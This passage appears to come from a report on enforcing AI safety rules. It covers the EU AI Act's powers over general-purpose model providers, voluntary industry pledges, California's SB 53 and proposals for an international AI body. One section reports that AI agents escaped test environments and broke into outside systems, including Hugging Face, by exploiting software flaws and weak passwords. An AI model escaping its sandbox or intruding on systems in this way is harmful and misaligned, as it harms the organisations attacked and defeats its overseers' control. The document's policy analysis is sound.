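Shorter certificate lifetimes should make the biggest authorities easier to remove. When certificates last 398 days, about a thirteenth of an authority's customers have to renew each month. In April 2025 the Forum voted to reduce the maximum in steps to 47 days by March 2029. If a browser maker then rejected only an authority's new certificates, nearly all of that authority's customers would move within seven weeks, and certificates already in use would keep working. This will work only if other authorities can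 take on those customers.

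## The EU's enforcement steps for general-purpose AI models

Under the AI Act, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can question AI developers, test their models, require them to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine them. These powers are roughly like those a browser maker has over a certificate authority. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement. Most of the bodies described so far depended on outsiders for any serious penalty, so the EU's experience may show whether questions and requests work better when the body making them can also impose fines. It is still early to judge, because the Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026 and by December had confirmed using just one of them, the request for information.

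### The rules and the Code of Practice

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Companies that offer such models in the EU, which the Act calls providers, have had legal duties since 2 August 2025.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers must also give some information to the authorities and to companies that build products on the model. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

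Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of that number is:

**Training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would take about 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train, just over the 10^25 threshold.

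Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers.

These duties are broad, and a Code of Practice turns them into more specific steps. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Signatories may use the Code to show that they comply with the Act until the EU has a formal technical standard, while other providers have to show compliance some other way.

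*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code of practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed at all. Meta still has all its duties under the AI Act, but it gave up a convenient way to prove compliance.

### The steps in the legal text

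The AI Office normally begins with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Act then provides these formal steps:

| Step | What the Commission needs first | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and complaints (Article 89) | Nothing | Nothing, because the AI Office keeps complaints confidential |
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | A reasoned suspicion on the panel's part | No duty to publish |
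| Information request (Article 91) | A legal basis and a stated purpose | No duty to publish |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Too little information, or a systemic risk to investigate | No duty to publish |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | For risk mitigation, an evaluation that raised serious concern | No duty to publish, though customers would notice a withdrawal |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | An offer from the provider | No duty to publish |
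| Fine (Article 101) | A finding that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | No duty to publish, though the Commission informs member states "as appropriate" |

Only the fine requires a full finding of non-compliance. The Commission can take the earlier steps on much weaker grounds and without a vote by a committee of governments. It must consult or inform the AI Board, where the member states sit, but the Board has no veto. A case is therefore less likely to stall as Iran's did at the IAEA.

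The lack of publicity is a weakness. ICAO's timetable ends in a public warning unless the state fixes the problem, whereas these articles don't require the Commission to announce anything. The Commission usually announces formal cases against large companies under its other laws and would probably do so here. But the early steps have few third-party consequences, because customers and investors can't react to steps they never hear about.

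#### Complaints and alerts

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* gives the text that lets the AI Office monitor providers, including how well signatories follow the Code. It also gives "downstream providers", the companies that build their own AI systems on somebody else's model, a right to complain. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which is open to everyone, excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A company whose servers an AI agent broke into could write to the Commission, but it would have no formal right to complain unless it also built something on the model. Employees of a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool.

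The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. Article 90 of the AI Act lets the panel send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel can do this without proving the risk, and the Commission decides whether to act on the alert.

#### Requests and evaluations

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

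The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", which caused some confusion because in other parts of EU law the term means the company may decline to answer. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, the AI Act also provides for such voluntary requests, but for certain AI systems rather than for models. A model provider that ignores a request under Article 91 risks a fine.

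If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand at least as much access as the provider's employees have, including to the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators tried. When it checks an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

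The Commission's inspection powers are strong because it decides what to examine. An AI provider could not weaken an inspection by narrowing its scope, as CrossCert, Symantec's Korean partner, did with its own audit.

#### Repairs, withdrawal and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, without first evaluating the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not mention an evaluation. As written, the article requires less preparation for a withdrawal than for measures to reduce a risk, which is slightly odd, although a court would probably expect the Commission to try the milder measure first. The article calls all of these measures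 "requests", but a provider that refuses one can be fined.

The Act's nearest equivalent to a corrective action plan is a set of binding commitments. In talks with the AI Office, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to make specific fixes. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the case without establishing that the provider did wrong. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments.

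The Commission can also skip most of these steps in an emergency. The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial look at the evidence suggests a breach. The Commission can do this before it opens formal proceedings. Articles 90 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so a company might argue in court that the Commission gave itself this power without a proper basis in the Act.

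Article 101 limits fines to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in sales could pay up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with sales below €500 million. Because the 3 percent is based on the previous year's sales, the maximum fine is a smaller share of current sales for a company that is growing quickly. If sales triple in a year, that share is 1 percent.

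Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, and up to ten if it keeps taking steps in the case. When setting the fine, it must consider any commitments the provider made under the Code, but the Act doesn't specify whether these should lower the amount. They probably help a provider that made an honest effort, but breaking a written commitment could count against the provider.

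### The first requests

The Commission spent the year before August 2026 in informal talks with providers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of them, describes this period as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, because 29 August was a Saturday and his clients are the kind of companies that received the requests.

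The AI Office sent two kinds of request. The first covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The second covered copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the second kind went to companies that had not published a training summary and had not taken part in the informal talks.

Sources disagree about how many companies received each kind of request. The most direct account comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, who said in October that about ten companies received requests about safety and about twenty received requests about copyright and data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures roughly match the total of more than 30 in GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mondaq says the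 copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies, but it may have mistaken the total for the copyright figure.

The Commission has not published a list of recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. She said that advanced models were becoming harder to assess, and that the Commission had also sent companies guidelines on how outside evaluators should test the models.

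### The agents that left their test environments

The Commission's most important case so far concerns AI agents, models that can act on a computer without a person directing each step. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that several of its models had escaped an isolated environment for testing their hacking skills. They used a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

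Anthropic then disclosed three incidents of its own. A testing partner, Irregular, had made a configuration error that gave Claude access to the real internet when it was supposed to be in a simulation. Claude got into the systems of three organisations, partly by exploiting weak passwords, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

In October the Commission asked both companies for more details. According to a report from the news site Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are getting technically harder to monitor. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission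 had their replies on 24 November.

In December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine. It would not establish that either company had broken the law, and the Commission could still close the case without a fine.

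### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The companies' best legal defence may be that the incidents happened during research. The Act excludes research and development on a model before its provider puts it on the market. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes the relevant recital, an explanatory paragraph in the law, which says the definition of a general-purpose model "should not cover" models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. Article 55 doesn't apply to models outside that definition.

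However, Article 55 mentions risks from the "development" of a model, and that word would have very little effect if duties began only at release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that some internal use of a model counts as putting it on the market, and takes a stricter view of models with systemic risk. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies' risk assessment had failed. It would then not have to show that the hacking itself broke the Act.

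The answer may also differ between incidents, because the research exemption is a much weaker defence for a model that customers could already use than for one the company had never released. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic's cases involved two named models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal one.

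Timing is another problem for the Commission. Both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine. The duties already applied, but a court might be reluctant to allow a penalty for conduct that could not be fined at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a poor risk assessment had continued into August.

### Early penalties or more dialogue

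Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve", according to Soares. They argued that nobody would take the system seriously unless the Commission penalised companies when it should. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, thought the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to ignore biological or loss-of-control risks just because nothing had visibly gone wrong.

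In November three other groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. Uuk reports that they also wanted the EU to verify what companies tell it. This second demand is probably more useful, because the heaviest duties in the Act rest on the companies' own descriptions of their models. Fines raise L in the deterrence inequality, but the threat of them does little if nobody can detect a false description, and only verification can raise p.

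The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls dialogues with providers a "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its enforcement powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. It adds that in one important way, nothing would change in August.

Ayres and Braithwaite would approve of starting this way. Engineers who explain a weakness in an informal meeting may be less open once they expect a fine. The AI Office also doesn't have the staff to fight every company at once. Soares reports that 145 people worked there in July, with 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a Swiss policy group, wants at least 160 people on the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI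 Office Actually Have?*

The critics are right that talks need an end date. The Act sets no time limit on dialogue, and a new model can be on sale for most of its commercial life while the Commission and the model's provider exchange letters. If dialogue isn't enough, the Commission could start an evaluation before resorting to a fine. An evaluation requires no finding and would produce evidence that a company's written answers can't.

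### Pressure from Washington

Most of the leading providers are American, and the American government objects to EU penalties on technology companies. Soares writes that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". The Trump administration prefers voluntary promises, such as the White House Accord of September 2026. Bloomberg notes that cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension.

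The Commission also conducts the EU's trade negotiations, so it has to weigh the cost of American retaliation when it considers a fine. This makes q, the chance that a detected breach leads to a penalty, lower than the legal text suggests. The Google fine shows that American pressure doesn't always prevent a penalty. The pressure may have more influence on less visible decisions, such as whether to open a case, because outsiders can't easily see why the Commission decided not to.

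The politics may have shifted slightly in the Commission's favour. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for global AI rules after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Virkkunen used the Hugging Face attack as an example of incidents that are often international and likely to recur. But a new Congress does not control the president's tariffs or threats day to day, so the Commission still has to expect some retaliation.

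### What the early steps have produced

OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the requests within a few months. The Commission says its earlier talks with providers helped improve how they assess and reduce risks. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't check which practices changed or whether the companies would have changed them anyway.

By December 2026 there was no public sign of an alert from the scientific panel, a formal evaluation, a request for measures, a binding commitment or a fine, though some of these could have happened in private. The public learned of the summer incidents from the companies' own disclosures. The Commission asked the two companies about the incidents in October, two months after its powers began, and had their replies about four months after OpenAI's disclosure. ICAO's procedure takes about as long to go from evidence to a public warning.

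The copyright requests may be a better early test of whether fines make the milder steps more effective. About twenty companies stayed out of the voluntary talks while the Commission could not penalise them, and they now face the same questions under threat of a fine. If most of them publish their training summaries over the next year, that would support Ayres and Braithwaite's claim that a credible penalty makes persuasion work better. The support would be limited, because writing a summary takes little work, whereas fixing a safety problem might require OpenAI or Anthropic to delay a valuable model. The Commission has not yet reported how many of the companies have complied.

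## Voluntary AI safety commitments and what happens when companies miss them

Outside the EU, AI companies have mostly accepted shared standards by signing pledges. Governments usually arrange the signing, and some pledges describe in detail what a developer should do. None of the four main pledges has a full enforcement ladder. When a company misses a commitment, journalists, campaign groups and politicians can complain, but they can't make a finding of non-compliance.

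| Pledge | Who judges compliance | Is a finding possible? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024) | Each company judges itself | No | Nothing specified |
| Hiroshima reporting framework (February 2025) | Nobody | No | Nothing specified |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | A board committee and an external auditor | An auditor could report failed controls | No legal penalty |
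| Paris Call (November 2026) | National authorities, with independent evaluators | Only under national law | Whatever national law provides |

### What companies promised

Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments at an international summit, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explains how the company would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so the companies share little more than a duty to have a framework and follow it. Britain and South Korea, which hosted the summit, did not appoint anyone to check that the companies kept their promises.

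TVC News reports that governments and companies had agreed to define common "red lines" at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They did not do so. Anthropic called that summit a "missed opportunity", and Britain declined to sign its declaration because it lacked substance.

The Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 governments published in October 2023, lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release. CISAC's *Sommet de Paris 2025 pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle*, a statement by copyright organisations, records that Italy, which then chaired the G7, announced a mechanism for verifying how far companies complied. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the mechanism, which in practice is a questionnaire. Twenty organisations answered in the first round in 2025, and the OECD published their answers without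 grading them.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An auditor's report could be the first step in graduated enforcement, but its usefulness would depend heavily on who sets the auditor's task, as CrossCert's audit showed.

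### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Call is separate from the declaration Britain rejected the year before. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the French presidency described it as the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That description seems overstated, given what companies had already signed in Seoul.

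Official lists of who signed the Paris declaration differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists all three added states as participants in the meeting. The Dutch government may have counted participants as signatories, or the three states may have signed later, since the declaration stayed open to new endorsements.

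OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the American Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. This commitment adds very little in a country whose authorities have no such standards. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), so two signatories might face quite different rules.

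Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A company could refuse an evaluator by claiming that the evaluation was disproportionate, and nobody is assigned to decide whether that claim is right. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* points out that the declaration has no sanctions or binding deadlines, and that no international authority can order a company to suspend a model. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked enforcement power.

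The Call is more useful for detecting breaches. Participants agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, which would make it easier to notice if one company skipped a test its competitors had run. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both measures could raise p in the deterrence inequality. On incident reports, participants agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

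Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where results are urgently needed. The Canadian copy omits "verification" from the same sentence, which may be a drafting error.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's test results and known risks. Google had promised such reports in the 2023 White House commitments and had agreed in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available. It published a six-page card on 16 April and added more detail later that month after critics called the card meagre.

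In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI in August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name the outside testers. Google told TIME that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It also said the institute received the model only after the public release.

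The dispute was mostly about the meaning of "deployed". The Seoul text sets no deadline for a report on a particular model and lets companies withhold some commercially sensitive information, so Google could argue that it had kept to the wording. It had a weaker case that it had kept to the purpose, because people were already using the model before the safety results were available. Nobody had the authority to rule on the dispute, whereas a body like ICAO's committee would have had to do so within a couple of weeks.

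Google did not concede a breach, but that November it published safety documents alongside its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have contributed to this, and so may SB 53, a California law signed in September that requires large developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The law defines "deploy" roughly as making a model available to others, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. A company could still try to claim that exception for an "experimental" release.

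### Companies that missed the Seoul deadline

A missing safety framework is the easiest kind of breach to detect, because anybody can check a company's website. The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish one. In March, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Mistral AI and Samsung were among those without one.

xAI published a draft during the summit and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies, pointed out in May that xAI had missed this second date as well. In July xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. xAI published both a final framework and a model card for Grok 4 in August.

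Public criticism may have led companies to publish these documents sooner, but it did not make them strict. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a model was that it lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. If an inspector checked only whether xAI had a framework and followed it, a model that lied 45 percent of the time could pass the inspection.

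The companies that published nothing remained signatories because the Seoul text has no procedure for removing them. Mistral AI, which had not delivered a safety framework under the Seoul pledge, later signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it must now give one to the AI Office.

### When a state makes a company's own promise binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Each company sets its own thresholds but is legally accountable for following them, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

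The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under the law in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and as a precaution had treated it as "High" risk for hacking under its framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging its developers' work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

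OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed, based on its tests, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability.

OpenAI wrote the clause and knows best what it meant, but its reading favours itself. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, to discourage drafters from leaving terms vague for their own benefit. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a safety framework the same way. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

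Before SB 53, an allegation like this would have been a matter of OpenAI's reputation. Now an official with subpoena powers could decide to examine the same evidence. But a $1 million penalty is very little for a company with billions of dollars in sales, so the main deterrent is probably the investigation and the publicity, at least for a single violation. Accusers can also face legal demands. In 2025 OpenAI had subpoenaed the Midas Project in its legal fight with Elon Musk.

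### Outside scorecards

Other outsiders grade many companies at once. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the academic researchers Wang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments of 2023. They turned each broad promise into specific questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published. The average score was about 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent.

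The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent, which suggests that companies can describe their security without helping thieves. A zero does not prove that a company's security was bad, because the method measures disclosure. A company with excellent security and no public description of it gets the same score as one with no security.

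The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes an AI Safety Index. Its staff collect public documents and send companies a questionnaire, and independent experts grade the results. In the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba a D−. In the area the index calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI smarter than people, no company got better than a D.

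Companies object that such grades miss much of their work. After an earlier edition, in July 2025, Google DeepMind said its approach to safety extended well beyond what the index had captured. The objection is reasonable for any score based on public documents, though a company can partly fix the problem by publishing more. The institute also campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, and panel members such as Stuart Russell, who later urged the EU to use its penalties, have strong views too. The institute publishes the evidence behind the grades, so readers can check whether the experts applied their standards consistently.

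The scorecards set no cut-off date for repairs, as Basel does, and involve no agreed corrective action plan. Their publishers can't require a company to answer, and no bank, customer or regulator has to react to a D grade. It is hard to say whether the grades change anything, because companies have published more safety documents in the same years that new laws began to require them.

### Changing the promise instead of keeping it

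Every step of graduated enforcement depends on comparing what a party did with a standard, so a party that can rewrite the standard on its own can avoid all of them.

Suppose a company has promised not to train a model beyond a certain level of ability until it has protected the model against theft by a foreign government. It reaches that level before the protection is ready. It can pause, which might cost it months of sales. It can also carry on and break the promise, or change the promise first and then carry on. Changing the promise brings the same gain, G, as breaking it, but leaves no breach to detect, so p and q no longer matter. The only possible loss comes from people who object to the change.

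Anthropic made the best-known change of this kind. In 2023 it promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

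Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published list of safety goals.

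Kaplan makes a serious argument that if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones may end up in the lead. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and the promise mattered most when it would be hard to keep. A company that had decided to be cautious because it relied on Anthropic's promise would now have reason to regret it. Kaplan's reasoning supports binding all the leading developers at once, which is what a shared standard is supposed to do.

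Smaller revisions attract less attention. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, Anthropic narrowed those rules so that they no longer required protection against theft by certain employees with access to its systems. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own protections stronger.

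Companies need some freedom to revise their safety commitments. The first safety frameworks dealt with AI abilities nobody had yet seen, and a rule that turns out to be useless should be dropped. ICAO and the Basel Committee also revise their standards, but a party in breach can't change them on its own.

SB 53 addresses part of the problem by requiring a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives critics a record of the change, but the company can still weaken its own rules. A stricter law could hold each model to the framework in force when its training began, or require an outside body to approve any change that weakens a safeguard.

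### The case for pledges

The main advantage of a pledge is speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine a model developer until August 2026. The Seoul signatories had about nine months to write their frameworks, and twelve had done so within about ten months. A legislature would also have struggled to write detailed rules in 2024 for models that companies were still learning to test.

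Pledges also produce information about how companies behave. Without the promise of public reports, journalists would have found it harder to make a story out of Google's missing model card, and Wang and colleagues would have had little to score. Chayes and Chayes would expect some companies to comply simply because a public promise gives their safety staff a document to cite in internal arguments. Downs would reply that companies pledge only what they already planned to do. The Seoul record partly supports both views, since most signatories published a framework but were free to make it undemanding.

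Some pledges later become law. SB 53 requires a document that OpenAI and Anthropic had already been writing voluntarily, and the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice were also able to build on those examples. The Paris Call might also become law, because it asks national authorities to establish or recognise the standards that companies will follow. As BetaKit noted, it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce it.

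A pledge can also delay a law by giving a reluctant government something to offer instead. It covers only those who sign, so Google can stay out of the Paris Call, whereas SB 53 applies to Google whether or not it agrees.

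## Proposed enforcement procedures for an international AI body

Voluntary pledges and the EU's rules do not reach every developer. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed an international body to enforce AI safety standards more widely, but no such body exists yet. The proposals borrow mainly from two designs. In a certification design, the body judges whether a country regulates AI properly, as ICAO does for aviation, and other countries restrict trade with those that fail. In a referral design, the body investigates breaches and refers serious cases to a more powerful one, as the IAEA does.

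### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies and would not cover military AI. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says a country could fail certification because its rules were too lax or because it did not enforce them. The IAIO would probably grade results as well as laws, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does.

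In one version, a certified country would have to license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. The suggested cut-offs are about 10^24 calculations for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. National regulators would inspect the companies. A country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to do the technical monitoring, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

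The IAIO's only penalty would be to withhold a certificate. Its members would then ban imports of products made with AI from the uncertified country, and could also stop selling it advanced chips. To make these measures more reliable, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring members to write the trade bans into their own laws to keep their certificates. Governments would then have to organise support to avoid punishing a breach, rather than to punish one. But fewer countries might join on these terms, and if a large market left, others might drop their bans too.

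*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes combining certification with international monitoring. The proposed International AI Agency would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes. It would first help evaluate models, then monitor whether countries followed agreed safeguards, and eventually try out data centre inspections. A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would stop countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation.

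Belfield compares the two to the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but his chip ban would not depend on a vote in the Security Council. It would probably also be easier to enforce than a ban on products made with AI, because a customs officer can identify a crate of chips more easily than they can tell whether a carmaker used an uncertified model to design its brakes. A chip ban would work slowly, though, because the chips a country already has would keep running.

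### Pausing development or referring a case

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers using more than an agreed amount of computing power would undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it considered the risks unacceptable.

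The institutes could impose a pause even on a developer that had followed every rule, if its model turned out to be too dangerous. That could help in an emergency, when a slow sequence of warnings would make little sense, as was the case with DigiNotar, the hacked certificate authority. But the institutes belong to governments, so a pause would probably need the support of the developer's home government.

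Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, gives the clearest enforcement ladder. He wants AI chips to keep signed records of how developers use them. An international body would use such records to check how much computing power went into a model, what kind of model it was, and whether the developer had completed the agreed safety tests. It would look more closely if the records were missing or didn't match what the developer had declared, if a training run exceeded an agreed size, or if an outsider credibly reported a breach. The response would then have three steps:

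1. After a first breach, the party must fix the problem and accept closer monitoring.
2. If the breach continues, the body suspends the party's certification, which limits its use of infrastructure covered by the scheme.
3. If the breach is serious or repeated, the body refers the case to a multilateral enforcement body. States may respond together with export controls or cut off access to shared computing power.

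Gomes does not specify who makes the finding, what majority it needs, how long the party has to comply or which body is responsible for enforcement. If that body were the Security Council, a permanent member could veto action. If it were a new body, governments would have to create it and agree on its voting rules.

Gomes's design includes one penalty that would need no vote. Chips that failed to check in on schedule with a licensing authority would lose some of their capabilities. But Gomes worries that governments could use remote controls against competitors or political opponents, so he wants several parties to approve measures such as slowing chips down. That would reduce the risk of abuse but bring back the negotiations that an automatic penalty is meant to avoid.

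*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends regular public assessments of whether countries keep their AI commitments, and says violations should damage a country's reputation. Specialists from Beijing and Cambridge led the work. For emergencies, it suggests joint action such as halting a model's deployment or freezing financial flows. Its closing table of recommendations lists what a global system should do, but does not specify votes, deadlines or the order of steps.

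### A hypothetical case: the skipped test

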